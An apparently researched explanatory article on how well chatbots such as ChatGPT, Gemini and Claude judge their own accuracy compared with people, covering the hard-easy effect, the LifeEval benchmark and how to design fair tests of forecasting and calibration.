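
### Future events were not the worst case

ChatGPT got 66.4% of its football predictions right and estimated 67.1%. Bard overestimated its football score by 9 percentage points, the largest error by any chatbot on future events. On the Oscars, Gemini's average estimate and average score were both 6.13 winners out of nine, while ChatGPT overestimated its score by 7 points, about as much as the people did.

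The other three tests produced much larger errors. ChatGPT's estimates made afterwards were 15 to 22 points too high, and Gemini's were 12 to 67 points too high. Only the Claude models' estimates were fairly close, ranging from 5 points too low to 11 points too high, but those models were not included in the football and Oscar tests.

Comparisons between the chatbots and people show the same pattern. Cash and colleagues list 24 comparisons of calibration, some from before a task and some from after it. The chatbot did better than people in 13, equally well in four and worse in seven. All seven come from the sketches, the trivia and the university facts. They also list 28 comparisons of discrimination. The chatbots did worse than people in four of these, none of which concerns a future event either.

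ChatGPT's weekly football estimates were about as close as a perfectly calibrated forecaster could have come. They missed the week's score by 9.4 points on average, compared with an overall gap of 0.7. With about 15 games a week, luck alone moves the score of a forecaster with a 66% hit rate by about 10 points in a typical week, and ChatGPT estimated close to 67% every time. People missed by an average of 15.7 points.

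The AUROC values on football are low for everyone, between 0.52 and 0.60, and much of this is due to chance in the games. If the favourite has a 60% chance of winning in half of the games and a 75% chance in the other half, an ideal forecaster who states exactly those probabilities is right 67.5% of the time, about as often as ChatGPT. A randomly chosen right prediction of hers has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one in 34% of cases, and the same confidence in 49%. Counting ties as half, her AUROC is 0.59. A value near 0.6 on football therefore doesn't show that a forecaster fails to know their limits, but the same value on trivia leaves a lot of room for improvement, because the answers already exist and someone could know them all.

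### Gemini's sketches and ChatGPT's university facts

On average, Gemini predicted before the test that it would recognise 10.03 of the 20 sketches. It recognised 0.93, and afterwards estimated that it had recognised 14.40.

Yet Gemini's AUROC on the sketches was 0.74, close to people's 0.79. When Gemini recognised a drawing, it usually gave that guess a higher confidence than its wrong ones. The 0.74 is uncertain because it rests on only 28 right guesses out of 600, an average of 0.93 in each of 30 runs, and 11 of the runs had none. Cash and colleagues put the plausible range at 0.62 to 0.85 and advise scepticism. Even if the figure is accurate, Gemini's confidence scores would have been of little use to anyone relying on its answers. If all 28 right guesses had been among the 100 with the highest confidence, 72 of those 100 would still have been wrong.

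Claude Sonnet's result on the university facts is almost the reverse. It got 19.28 of the 30 questions right and afterwards estimated 20.26, which is good calibration, but its AUROC was 0.52, so its confidence ratings barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

ChatGPT did badly on both measures there. It got 16.30 of the 30 questions right, when random guessing would have got about 15, and estimated its score at 22.92. Nobody could look these facts up, and ChatGPT had no information about which university they came from, so a sensible estimate would have been 16 or 17. People got 15.45 right and afterwards estimated 16.72.

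How chatbots compare with people on discrimination depends partly on the method. The values in the table pool all the answers from each group. This puts people at a disadvantage, because one person's 90% may mean no more than another's 70%, and mixing their answers hides how well each person can tell their own right answers from their wrong ones. When the researchers calculated an AUROC for each participant and averaged the results, people rose from 0.52 to 0.57 on the university facts and scored higher than both Claude models. *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*, a separate comparison of people with GPT-4 on several kinds of task, is also less favourable to the chatbot than the pooled figures. It reports that GPT-4 answered more accurately than people did, but that its confidence followed changes in accuracy less closely than theirs.

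### Estimates before and after a task

Psychologists ask people to estimate their score before and after a task to find out whether doing the task teaches them about their own performance. In the last three tests, nobody learned their score between the two estimates, so the only new information came from answering the questions.

Cash and colleagues explain the difference between people and chatbots with a theory from the psychologist Asher Koriat, who distinguished three kinds of evidence people use to judge their own performance. The first is the task itself, since some words, for example, are harder to memorise than others. The second is the conditions, such as whether a word came at the end of a list, where words are easier to recall. The third is how the task felt, including how quickly an answer came to mind. Chatbots could have learned from their training text which tasks are hard,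 but the researchers presume they have no sense of effort or ease. If so, answering 20 questions gives them little new evidence about how well they did.

The sketch results fit the theory best. People's estimates were wrong by an average of 2.95 sketches beforehand and 2.36 afterwards, while ChatGPT's error grew from 1.47 to 3.67 and Gemini's from 9.10 to 13.47. On the university facts, people's error shrank from 4.84 questions to 4.28, a change of borderline statistical significance, while the errors of ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonnet all grew.

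The trivia results fit this pattern less well. Beforehand, people estimated that they would get 11.15 of 22 questions right, very close to their true average of 11.52. Afterwards they estimated 9.69, fewer than the 11 they could expect from tossing a coin. Their average error hardly changed, but as a group they went from well calibrated to underconfident. Sonnet's error on the same questions fell from 2.15 to 1.44.

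Claude Haiku, the smaller of the two Claude models, was the exception. Its error fell in both tests it took, from 2.50 to 2.07 on trivia and from 3.98 to 3.64 on the university facts. The researchers don't explain this and say only that it deserves further study.

After the task, people lowered their average estimate in all three tests, and Haiku lowered its estimate in both of its tests. ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonnet raised theirs every time. Whether the change improved calibration depended on the first estimate. Sonnet's estimate rose by about one question in both tests, which helped on trivia, where it had been underconfident, and hurt on the university facts, where its first estimate had been almost exactly right. Haiku started out overconfident, so any reduction of a suitable size would have improved its calibration. Its AUROC of 0.48 on trivia suggests that the reduction was not based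 on information about how well it had answered.

The same doubt applies to people, who may simply feel less sure of themselves after a hard test. The sketches offer better evidence that people learned something. Their average estimate fell only slightly, from 13.10 to 12.87, but individual errors shrank by a fifth. Cash and colleagues report on an earlier poster about the first three studies that the drop in the average was not statistically significant. For errors to shrink that much with so little change in the average, some people must have raised their estimates and others lowered theirs, mostly in the right direction.

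Many of the models in a study by Xu, Wen and colleagues also became more confident after answering, according to *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025). The study, *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3, which are models of the same era.

### Nine winners, however often a chatbot is asked

Gemini's perfect calibration on the Oscars rests on very little evidence. It made 135 predictions over 15 runs, but they covered only nine awards. If it correctly named the same Best Actor in every run, a loss for that actor would have lowered its average score from 6.13 to 5.13, and the paper would have reported an overestimate of 11 percentage points.

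Asking a chatbot the same question again reduces the effect of variation between its replies, but not of luck in the outcomes. If a forecaster has a 68% chance of being right on each of nine separate awards, her score will typically differ from 68% by about 16 points, however many times she repeats her predictions. The paper's statistical tests leave out this uncertainty because they treat each run as a new participant. They also leave it out for the 106 people, who all faced the same nine awards, though people probably disagreed more about the winners than 15 runs of one chatbot did.

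Cash and colleagues acknowledge that repeated conversations with a chatbot are not independent in the way that different people are. They suggest that a higher temperature, a setting that makes a model's replies more varied, could reduce the problem. The runs would then differ more, but they would still cover only nine awards, and fixing that requires asking about more events.

If a chatbot always gave the same answers to the same questions, the choice of questions would typically shift its score by up to about 10 points on the 22 trivia questions and 9 points on the 30 university facts, but only 4 points on the 134 football games. ChatGPT's 15-point overestimate on trivia could therefore be partly due to which questions were chosen. The 22-point overestimate on the university facts is harder to explain that way, and the choice of questions cannot explain Gemini's 67-point overestimate on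 the sketches. Football was the best measured of the five, and ChatGPT was well calibrated on it.

The chatbots may not be fully independent either. On trivia, five of the six pairs of chatbots tended to be confident about the same questions, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.64. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models' predictions of whether they can solve a problem, and attributes it to a shared mechanism. If these four chatbots also share one, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four unrelated systems would be.

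The data can't show whether future events are easier to judge than other questions, because no model was tested on both. ChatGPT-3.5 predicted the football and the Oscars, ChatGPT-4 guessed the sketches, and ChatGPT-4o answered the trivia and the university questions. Google's chatbot changed even more often. Any difference between the Oscars and the sketches could therefore come from the questions or from the model, and reading images was a fairly new ability for chatbots in the spring of 2024.

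The tests differed in other ways too. A random guess is right half the time on football and trivia, a fifth of the time on the Oscars and almost never on a sketch. The researchers also supplied useful evidence for the future events, such as team records and review scores, but nothing comparable for the trivia.

Three models each took two of the sketch, trivia and university tests. ChatGPT-4o and Haiku 3.5 both answered the trivia and university questions within a few weeks. ChatGPT's overestimate rose from 15 points on the trivia to 22 on the university facts, and Haiku's rose from 2 to 11. But both also got fewer answers right on the university facts, and overconfidence tends to grow as questions get harder, so the increase may be due to difficulty rather than the type of question. Gemini 1.5 Flash took the sketch and trivia tests eight months apart and overestimated its score by 67 points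 on the sketches and 30 on the trivia. It scored 5% on the sketches and 45% on the trivia, a difference so large that the comparison reveals little about the effect of question type.

### How a stronger claim reached the public

In the paper's abstract, Cash and colleagues report that people and chatbots judged their own performance about equally well, with the chatbots slightly ahead, and that both tended to be overconfident. They also report that the chatbots, especially ChatGPT and Gemini, often failed to adjust their confidence after a task. The abstract does not claim that one kind of question exposes chatbots' weaknesses more than another.

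The stronger claim comes from the university's news article. Bittel wrote the words about future events and "more subjective topics" himself rather than quoting the researchers. His example of a future event is the Academy Awards, where Gemini was perfectly calibrated and ChatGPT was about as overconfident as people.

In *The overconfidence of LLMs*, a Psychonomic Society podcast interview, the researchers again say they avoided easy facts. Oppenheimer adds that a person with a map would also name every capital correctly and be sure of it. They wanted questions that left room for doubt, and the trivia and university facts did so without being about the future or anyone's opinion. Oppenheimer also says that the sketches had a known answer. Near the end, Cash contrasts facts, which they had studied, with "messy beliefs", which he would like to look into. The news article thus turned a contrast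 between easy and hard questions into one between factual questions and questions about future or subjective matters.

The interview contains slips of memory as well. Cash recalls that Gemini expected to recognise about 12 sketches, recognised one and claimed 16. The paper has 10.03, 0.93 and 14.40, and the chatbot that claimed 16 was ChatGPT. Oppenheimer says he believes that ChatGPT and Gemini were always overconfident. The exceptions in the paper are ChatGPT on football and Gemini on the Oscars, both of them future events. (ChatGPT was probably overconfident on the Oscars, but 15 runs were too few to establish it.)

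The statement that only people adjust after a task has a similar history. On their poster, Cash and colleagues concluded that chatbots' judgements, unlike people's, become less accurate afterwards. At that point they had before-and-after estimates for only two chatbots, on the sketches. Adding the Claude models led them to soften the claim in the abstract to say that chatbots "often fail" to adjust. Bittel, writing when the full paper came out, still says that only the humans appeared able to adjust, overlooking Haiku. In the same article, Cash gives the example of people who expect 18 right answers, get 15 and afterwards estimate 16. This is close to what happened with the university facts, but not with the trivia, where people had no overconfidence to correct and lowered their estimates anyway.

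Neuroscience News' *AI Chatbots Overestimate Themselves, and Don’t Realize It* reprinted the university's article and added a summary in which Gemini "performed worst yet believed it did best". Gemini did have the lowest score on the sketches and on trivia, but ChatGPT's estimate of its own score was higher than Gemini's both times. The paper's abstract, which is more careful, appears lower on the same page.

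### Newer models

The newest chatbot in the five tests, Claude Sonnet 3.7, dates from early 2025, and Anthropic and its rivals have released several generations of models since. Follow-up studies have asked newer models how confident they are before and after tasks on coding, facts, logic and mathematics, but none included questions about football, the Oscars or sketches.

Barkan and colleagues ran the test closest to the original comparison. They gave 499 multi-step programming problems to ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asked each model after every step how likely it was to succeed. All ten were overconfident. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became substantially less so. Models that reason at length before acting judged themselves no better than the rest,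 and sometimes worse, although the researchers had expected them to do better.

They also tested models that were told their results, which Cash and colleagues had withheld after the practice round. Each model could accept or decline nine programming contracts in turn. It earned a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure, and the researchers chose tasks so that it could solve about half of them. After eight contracts, every model still put its chance of success above 50%. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 nevertheless began to decline many more contracts and made more money. This was mainly because they became more cautious overall, as their ability to tell which tasks they could solve improved only slightly.

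The chatbots' results look better in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026), which asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after answering each question. On mathematics, Sonnet's ECE fell from 0.19 before answering to 0.11 afterwards, and its AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.79. On logic problems, GPT-5.4's ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.29. On factual questions, neither model's ECE changed by more than 0.01, perhaps because recalling a fact involves little work that a model could learn from.

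These ECE values probably make the models look worse calibrated than they would in ordinary use. Kale selected questions so that no more than 65% of a model's answers were right, and a model that normally gets 90% right will seem overconfident on them. The selection was the same before and after answering, so the improvement in ECE is easier to trust than the values themselves.

The improvement doesn't directly contradict the earlier finding, because Kale had each model judge a single answer it had just written, while Cash and colleagues asked for an estimated total over a round of 10 to 22 answers. A model can find a mistake in a worked solution by rereading it. A one-word guess about a sketch gives it much less to check, and it then has to turn 20 such judgements into a count. Asking one current model for both kinds of estimate on the same questions would show whether newer models have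 become better at judging themselves or whether a single answer is just easier to judge.

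## Telling question type apart from difficulty

Overconfidence usually grows as questions get harder. A test that compares trivia with future events can therefore seem to show an effect of question type when one set was simply more difficult. Suppose a system gives these results on three sets:

| Set | Right | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future events | 55% | 65% | +10 points |
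| Sketches | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Trivia | 95% | 85% | −10 points |

In all three rows, the system's confidence is 37.5% plus half its accuracy, whatever the questions are about. It appears overconfident about the future but not about trivia because the questions about the future were harder. If the tester had chosen obscure trivia and one-sided football matches, the same system would have looked overconfident about trivia and underconfident about the future.

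If a system were equally confident on easy and hard questions, each point of lost accuracy would add one point of overconfidence. Difficulty can add more than that only if the system becomes more confident on questions it gets wrong more often. In the study by Cash and colleagues, Gemini overestimated its score by 37 points more on the sketches than on the trivia, but it also scored 40 points lower on the sketches, so difficulty could account for the whole increase.

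### The hard-easy effect in people

The hard-easy effect is the tendency to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff drew attention to it in 1977, using questions with two possible answers and a confidence scale from 50% to 100%. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) reports that people were overconfident on sets where they got fewer than about 75% right and underconfident on easier sets. *The trouble with overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) describes the same reversal in people's estimates of their own performance.

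The effect can arise even when people don't tend to overrate themselves. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) explains how random error can make the same judgements look overconfident or underconfident, depending on the analysis. Suppose a woman answers 150 hard questions, each with a 60% chance of being right, and 150 easy ones with a 90% chance. She mistakes a third of each kind for the other, so she states 90% confidence on 50 of the hard questions and 60% on 50 of the easy ones.

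A respondent might give 300 answers with a mean confidence of 75% and get 75% of them right. When her answers are sorted by difficulty, she seems overconfident by 10 points on the hard questions, where her mean confidence is 70% and she gets 60% right. She seems underconfident by 10 points on the easy ones, where her mean confidence is 80% and she gets 90% right. When the same answers are sorted by confidence instead, she is right on 80% of those she gave 90% confidence and on 70% of those she gave 60%.

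Juslin and colleagues also identify two measurement problems. When confidence is stated on a scale from 50% to 100%, errors in using the scale can only produce overconfidence in someone who is guessing and underconfidence in someone who gets everything right. These errors therefore make people look more overconfident on hard sets and more underconfident on easy ones. Luck also distorts the comparison, because the score on a set is used both to measure its difficulty and to calculate overconfidence. Suppose someone has 75% confidence and a 75% chance of being right on four equally hard sets, but happens to score 80% on two and 70% on the other two. The two sets with lower scores will look harder, and the person will look more overconfident on them.

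To correct for luck, researchers can measure difficulty on one half of the questions and overconfidence on the other. Juslin and colleagues did this with 17 results from their own laboratory and also corrected for the ends of the scale. Before both corrections, overconfidence fell by 0.63 points for each extra point of accuracy. Afterwards it fell by 0.20 points, which was not clearly different from zero. They urge caution about that figure because each correction relies on its own assumptions.

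In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, Merkle (2009) concludes from mathematics rather than an experiment that all types of judge will almost always show the effect. Finding it in a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot thinks like a person. Whatever its cause, anyone comparing question types has to control for it.

### Trick questions and random samples

Sets of questions can differ in ways other than difficulty. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) argue in *Probabilistic Mental Models* that people use clues to answer many trivia questions. Someone who doesn't know which of two German cities is larger may remember that only one of them has a football team in the top league. In 91% of such pairs among West Germany's large cities, the city with the team was larger. A person who had learned this from experience could state about 90% confidence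 and be well calibrated on pairs drawn at random.

Question writers rarely choose questions at random. They are more likely to ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong, than to ask about Berlin and Rome. Clues that usually work therefore fail more often on these questions than elsewhere, but people's confidence still reflects how well the clues usually work.

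To test this, Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 80 students 50 general knowledge questions from an earlier study and 300 questions about which of two cities had more inhabitants. The 300 covered every pair among 25 cities drawn at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 people. On general knowledge, the students got 52.9% right with a mean confidence of 66.7%, so they were overconfident by 13.8 points. On the cities, they got 71.7% right with a mean confidence of 70.8%. In a second experiment, with 97 new students and a new draw of cities, overconfidence was 14 to 16 points on general knowledge and 2 to 4 on cities.

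Griffin and Tversky objected in 1992 that the city questions were also much easier, so the hard-easy effect could explain the whole difference. They asked about pairs of US states on three topics and found overconfidence on all three, with people getting 68%, 51% and 49% of the answers right.

Gigerenzer and colleagues had themselves compared the two kinds of question at equal difficulty. They picked 50 city questions that students had found as hard as the 50 general knowledge questions, and overconfidence returned at much the same level. The subject of the questions apparently made little difference. But this way of matching almost guarantees overconfidence. The city questions that most people got wrong are the ones where the usual clues mislead, so a set picked for difficulty contains more misleading questions than a random sample would.

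Juslin and colleagues had a better comparison because they could match whole studies. They collected 35 results from randomly sampled question sets and 95 from sets that researchers had selected in other ways. Mean confidence was 73% in both groups, but people got 72% right on the random sets and 64% on the selected ones. Juslin and colleagues then took sets where people got less than 70% right and matched the two groups on accuracy, at an average of 65%. Overconfidence was 5 points on the random sets and 10 on the selected ones. Difficulty can't explain this 5-point difference, but selection may not explain all of it, because the studies also differed in other ways.

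Random sampling doesn't remove all overconfidence, as those 5 points on hard random sets show. Harvey (1997), reviewing the debate, also concludes that some remains after researchers correct how they select questions. He adds that those who blame random error seem to use "overconfidence" to mean something other than what psychologists had set out to explain.

The kind of judgement a tester asks for can matter as much as the questions. After each block of 50 questions, Gigerenzer and colleagues asked the students how many they had got right. On general knowledge, the students had been far too confident in single answers, but they underestimated their total by only about one. On the city questions, their confidence in single answers had been accurate, but they underestimated their total by about nine. An estimated total on one type of question is therefore not comparable with confidence in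 single answers on another.

### Forecasts compared with general knowledge

In their basketball study, Ronis and Yates found that people were more overconfident about general knowledge than about upcoming games. This may be because people feel surer about facts that somebody already knows, as Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest. Or the general knowledge questions may have been more misleading, since people write such questions to test each other, whereas the games come from a league's schedule. To separate these explanations, a tester would need to compare the games with randomly drawn facts that are equally hard to get right.

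Tannenbaum and colleagues' own Chicago Bulls experiment avoids this problem because all the fans judged the same game. The 9-point difference between the two groups must therefore come from the wording, not from difficulty. But a single game can't show which group was better calibrated.

### LifeEval, one question at many levels of difficulty

The equivalent for language models is a test that changes only the difficulty of a question. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) built one called LifeEval in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. In a typical question, an American man has lived to at least 25, and the model has to guess his age at death and state how likely the guess is to be within 5 years of the truth. Other versions change the sex, the age already reached, or the margin, which can be 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

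No particular man is involved, so there is no single outcome to wait for. The researchers instead calculate the chance that the guess is close enough from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration, which give the probability of dying at each age. For a person who has reached age *a*, a guess *k* and a margin *r*, that chance is

$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i, \qquad S_i = \prod_{j=a}^{i-1}(1-q_j)$$

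Here *q<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that someone who reaches age *i* dies at that age, and *S<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of living to age *i*. If the risk were 10% at every age, an 80-year-old would have a 10% chance of dying at 80, 9% at 81 and 8.1% at 82. A guess of 81 with a margin of one year would then have a 27.1% chance of being right.

This scoring avoids two problems that affect most tests. The model's score on each question is a probability rather than a hit or a miss, so luck in the outcomes does not affect it. The researchers also measure difficulty by the best score any guess could achieve, not by the model's own score, so luck cannot affect both the score and the measure of difficulty.

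Averaged over 11 models, confidence changed much less with the margin than it should have. When the margin increased from 1 year to 20 years, average confidence rose by 46 points, from 34.2% to 80.5%, while the true probability of success rose by 82 points, from 9.6% to 92.0%.

Michael and colleagues summarise each model's reaction in a coefficient that is about 0 if confidence falls in step with the chance of success and about 1 if confidence does not vary with difficulty. They also looked for signs that a model was using the life tables. The table gives the coefficient for all answers and for those without such signs.

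| Model | Mean confidence (%) | ECE | Coefficient | Answers with strong signs of the tables (%) | Coefficient without any signs (answers left) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning models** | | | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4 | 0.025 | 0.09 | 71.0 | 0.08 (35) |
| o3 | 54.1 | 0.029 | 0.19 | 50.1 | 0.41 (36) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.2 | 0.031 | 0.05 | 71.5 | 0.05 (45) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 53.1 | 0.040 | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.18 (692) |
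| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8 | 0.063 | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.26 (483) |
| **Chat models** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 59.8 | 0.085 | 0.60 | 0.0 | 0.60 (706) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.6 | 0.098 | 0.19 | 34.9 | 0.24 (261) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.7 | 0.124 | 0.78 | 0.7 | 0.77 (709) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9 | 0.142 | 0.94 | 9.9 | 0.90 (252) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0 | 0.185 | 0.87 | 7.5 | 0.88 (238) |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8 | 0.267 | 1.00 | 0.0 | 0.99 (731) |

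All the models except the smallest Llama guessed ages about equally well, with average scores of 53% to 54.5% against a best possible 56.8%. The models differed in how well they judged their guesses. Claude Haiku 3's confidence averaged about 80% and barely depended on the margin. The correlation between confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

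The three best-calibrated models also seemed to rely most on the life tables. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 read the reasoning that came with each of the 8,261 answers and look for evidence that the answer drew on the tables. It found strong evidence in 22% of them, weak evidence in 27% and none in the rest. This check is imperfect because a model can use a number without mentioning its source, and because Claude Sonnet 4 was one of the models being tested.

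Knowledge of the tables can't explain the whole advantage of the reasoning models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no sign of using the tables, yet its coefficient was 0.18, compared with 0.60 for GPT-4o and 0.77 for DeepSeek-V3 on similar numbers of answers. The last figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 are unreliable because very few of their answers show no sign of using the tables.

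Whether using the tables spoils the test is also debatable. DeepSeek trained R1 from the same base model as V3, so both had probably seen the same tables, but V3's answers hardly ever showed strong evidence of them. Reasoning at length may have let R1 recall the figures and add them up, as a good forecaster would. If so, R1's result shows that a model can turn known rates into sensible confidence, but not how R1 would set its confidence without rates to recall.

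The division into reasoning and chat models is rough because it follows companies' marketing. Gemini 2.5 Flash counts as a chat model but solved 97% of the logic puzzles in another part of the study, as many as o3 did, while the two Claude Sonnet models solved fewer than half. Most of the chat models were also older. Reasoning, size and age could each explain part of the gap. Companies have since replaced all of these models.

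### The same models on other questions

The study also included five existing sets of questions. Averaging the published results for the 11 models gives the following:

| Questions | Right (%) | Confidence (%) | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ: science facts, four options | 96.2 | 91.0 | −5.2 |
| SAT-EN: questions on a passage, four options | 94.4 | 82.0 | −12.4 |
| BoolQ: trivia, true or false | 82.0 | 92.4 | +10.5 |
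| LSAT-AR: logic puzzles, five options | 58.6 | 84.0 | +25.5 |
| LifeEval: age at death | 53.4 | 60.6 | +7.2 |
| HaluEval: is this ready-made answer right? | 52.1 | 68.9 | +16.8 |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the other four, as the hard-easy effect predicts. But difficulty alone doesn't explain how the sets rank by overconfidence. The models were less overconfident on LifeEval than on the BoolQ trivia, even though they scored 29 points lower on LifeEval.

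The difference is clearest for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which solved 41.9% of the logic puzzles with 80.9% confidence and scored 54.5% on LifeEval with 53.1% confidence. Its accuracy was about 13 points lower on the puzzles, but its overconfidence was about 40 points higher, so at least 27 of those 40 points must come from something other than difficulty. A likely reason is that the difficulty of a LifeEval question is apparent from the question itself. A guess at someone's age is clearly unlikely to be right to within one year, but there is no such warning when a model goes wrong halfway through a logic puzzle.

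The models judged their own accuracy better on predictions of when a person will die, which nobody can know, than on puzzles with one provable answer. This counts against the idea that questions without a ready answer are especially good at exposing overconfidence.

The other sets are harder to compare. On HaluEval, the models rated answers they were given, about half of which the researchers knew were false, so the 52.1% reflects the mix of answers, not the models' skill. On BoolQ, eight of the 11 models scored between 83% and 86%. Such a narrow range may mean that some answers in the key are wrong or debatable, which would make every model look overconfident.

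Later tests also find more overconfidence on harder questions. *Beyond Confidence* (May 2026) tested 12 language models on a standard and a hard set of tasks, and reports a larger gap between confidence and accuracy on the hard set for every model. The average gap rose from 20 points to 42. The model listed as Claude went from slightly underconfident on the standard set to overconfident by 20 points on the hard one.

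One reason may be that models are poor judges of difficulty. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found that models taking a graduate economics exam could identify the very hardest tasks, but their difficulty ratings for the rest barely matched how often they succeeded. Adding a red herring to the problems lowered the share of correct answers by about 13 percentage points on average, and the drop was largest on problems the models had rated easy. These problems were like trick questions for the models, since nothing about them seemed to call for lower confidence.

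### Designing a comparison that separates the two

A tester who wants to know whether future events make a model more overconfident than trivia does can proceed as follows:

1. Draw each set at random from a complete list, such as all the fixtures in a season or all cities above a certain size, so that neither contains more trick questions than the other.
2. Keep the model, the instructions and the kind of judgement the same. Confidence in single answers on one set and an estimated total on the other won't do.
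3. Vary the difficulty within each type. Football can include both one-sided and even matches, and trivia both famous and obscure subjects. The two ranges have to overlap.
4. Estimate difficulty without using the answers that will later measure overconfidence. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) takes it from the results of other models in a group of eight, leaving out the one under test. Splitting the questions in half also works.
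5. Compare the types at equal accuracy, and report accuracy and confidence for each type at each level of difficulty.

If the formats differ, raw accuracy is a poor measure of difficulty because guessing helps more when there are fewer options. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) corrects for this with

$$\text{corrected accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

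where *K* is the number of options. A score of 60% becomes 0.2 with two options and 0.5 with five, so 60% on five-way questions corresponds to 75% on two-way ones. The correction doesn't make the formats equivalent in other respects, and it is safer to give both types the same number of options from the start.

An invented example shows why the results need to stay separate. Each cell gives mean confidence and then overconfidence:

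| | Hard questions (60% right) | Easy questions (80% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 70%, +10 points | 80%, 0 |
| Future events | 64%, +4 points | 74%, −6 points |

At both levels of difficulty, the model is 6 points less overconfident about future events than about trivia. But a tester who compared easy trivia with hard future events would find overconfidence of 0 and +4 points, and conclude the opposite. A pooled figure also depends on the mix of questions. Michael and colleagues report 9 points of overconfidence over all their questions, about two thirds of which come from BoolQ and HaluEval. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) gives each subject area equal weight, so that large numbers of easy questions don't hide poor calibration on hard ones.

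Discrimination needs a similar control, because a model can get a good AUROC by being less confident on questions that every model finds hard. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) controls for this by comparing right and wrong answers only between questions that the same share of other models had solved. The paper tests a method that estimates confidence from a model's record on earlier tasks. The method's AUROC lead over the model's stated confidence was 0.08 on all questions and 0.05 at equal difficulty, so part of the lead came from recognising hard questions.

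The number of questions determines how small a difference the test can detect. With 200 questions per cell and 60% of them right, luck typically moves the difference in accuracy between two cells by about 5 points, nearly as much as the 6-point effect in the example. Halving that error takes four times as many questions, about 800 per cell. It is easy to find that many trivia questions, but a football league that plays about 15 games a week would need roughly a year of weekly rounds to supply them.

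## Building a test from future events

A tester who can't spend a year collecting football results has to use events from many fields, such as elections, fuel prices and court rulings. Few of these have both a set date and an official result, as football matches do, so the tester has to decide exactly what to ask, when the system must answer, what it may read first and how to establish what happened.

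### Finding questions and writing criteria

Most testers begin with existing questions from prediction markets or forecasting platforms. On a market such as Polymarket, people bet on outcomes, and the price of a bet serves as a probability. On Metaculus, a forecasting platform, users submit probabilities, and the site combines them into a crowd forecast.

Many of these questions are useless for a test. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, collected about 10,000 questions from the first seven months of 2025 and kept 392. They threw out, for example, "Daily coinflip" and a question about whether its author would receive 10,000 units of a site's play money. Their first filter removed markets with little trading. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that such filters also remove many good questions, especially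 those that open and close too quickly to attract many forecasts.

The choice of site also affects which topics the questions cover. Polymarket leans towards cryptocurrency prices and sport, according to Paleka and colleagues, while Manifold, a play-money site, has many personal questions, such as whether the author will go to the gym. A test of calibration on future events may therefore mainly measure calibration on cryptocurrency prices. To guard against this, a tester can fix the number of questions per topic before any system answers, and report the results by topic.

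Each question then needs rules, fixed in advance, for deciding its outcome. The rules should name a source, a threshold and a deadline. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a question about the average US price of regular petrol in April 2026, which Metaculus settled at $4.103 a gallon using figures from eia.gov, a US government website. A tester could turn this into a yes-or-no question by asking whether the price on that website will be above $4.00 "as first published". Without those last three words, a revision in June might reverse the outcome. Before the launch, the tester can give two people a few invented outcomes, such as a price of exactly $4.00 or a month with no published figure, and see whether they settle the question the same way.

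### Fixing the date and what the system may read

Every system and person in a comparison has to answer at the same time, because a question gets easier as its outcome approaches. Predicting April's average petrol price takes forecasting on 1 April but mostly arithmetic by 29 April, when anyone can look up the prices for the past four weeks. The time between the forecast and the outcome is called the forecast horizon. A tester who wants questions about future events to be as hard as trivia questions can adjust their difficulty by changing the horizon.

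The test measures different skills depending on what the system may read. If the system sees only the question, it has to rely on its training. If every system gets the same package of articles, differences in their scores come from how they use the evidence. With open web access, the scores also depend on how well each system searches. Trivia questions in the same comparison need the same access rules, since a chatbot that can search for news but not for facts would seem worse at trivia than it is.

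The tester must also decide whether the system may see the crowd's forecast. A system that finds the current market price can copy it and match the crowd without doing any forecasting. Paleka and colleagues suggest showing the price to every system and measuring how much each improves on it. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, hid the outside forecast in their main test. When they revealed it, the models' own forecasts improved on it only about half as much as when it was hidden, probably because the models stayed closer to what they had seen.

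### Choosing baselines

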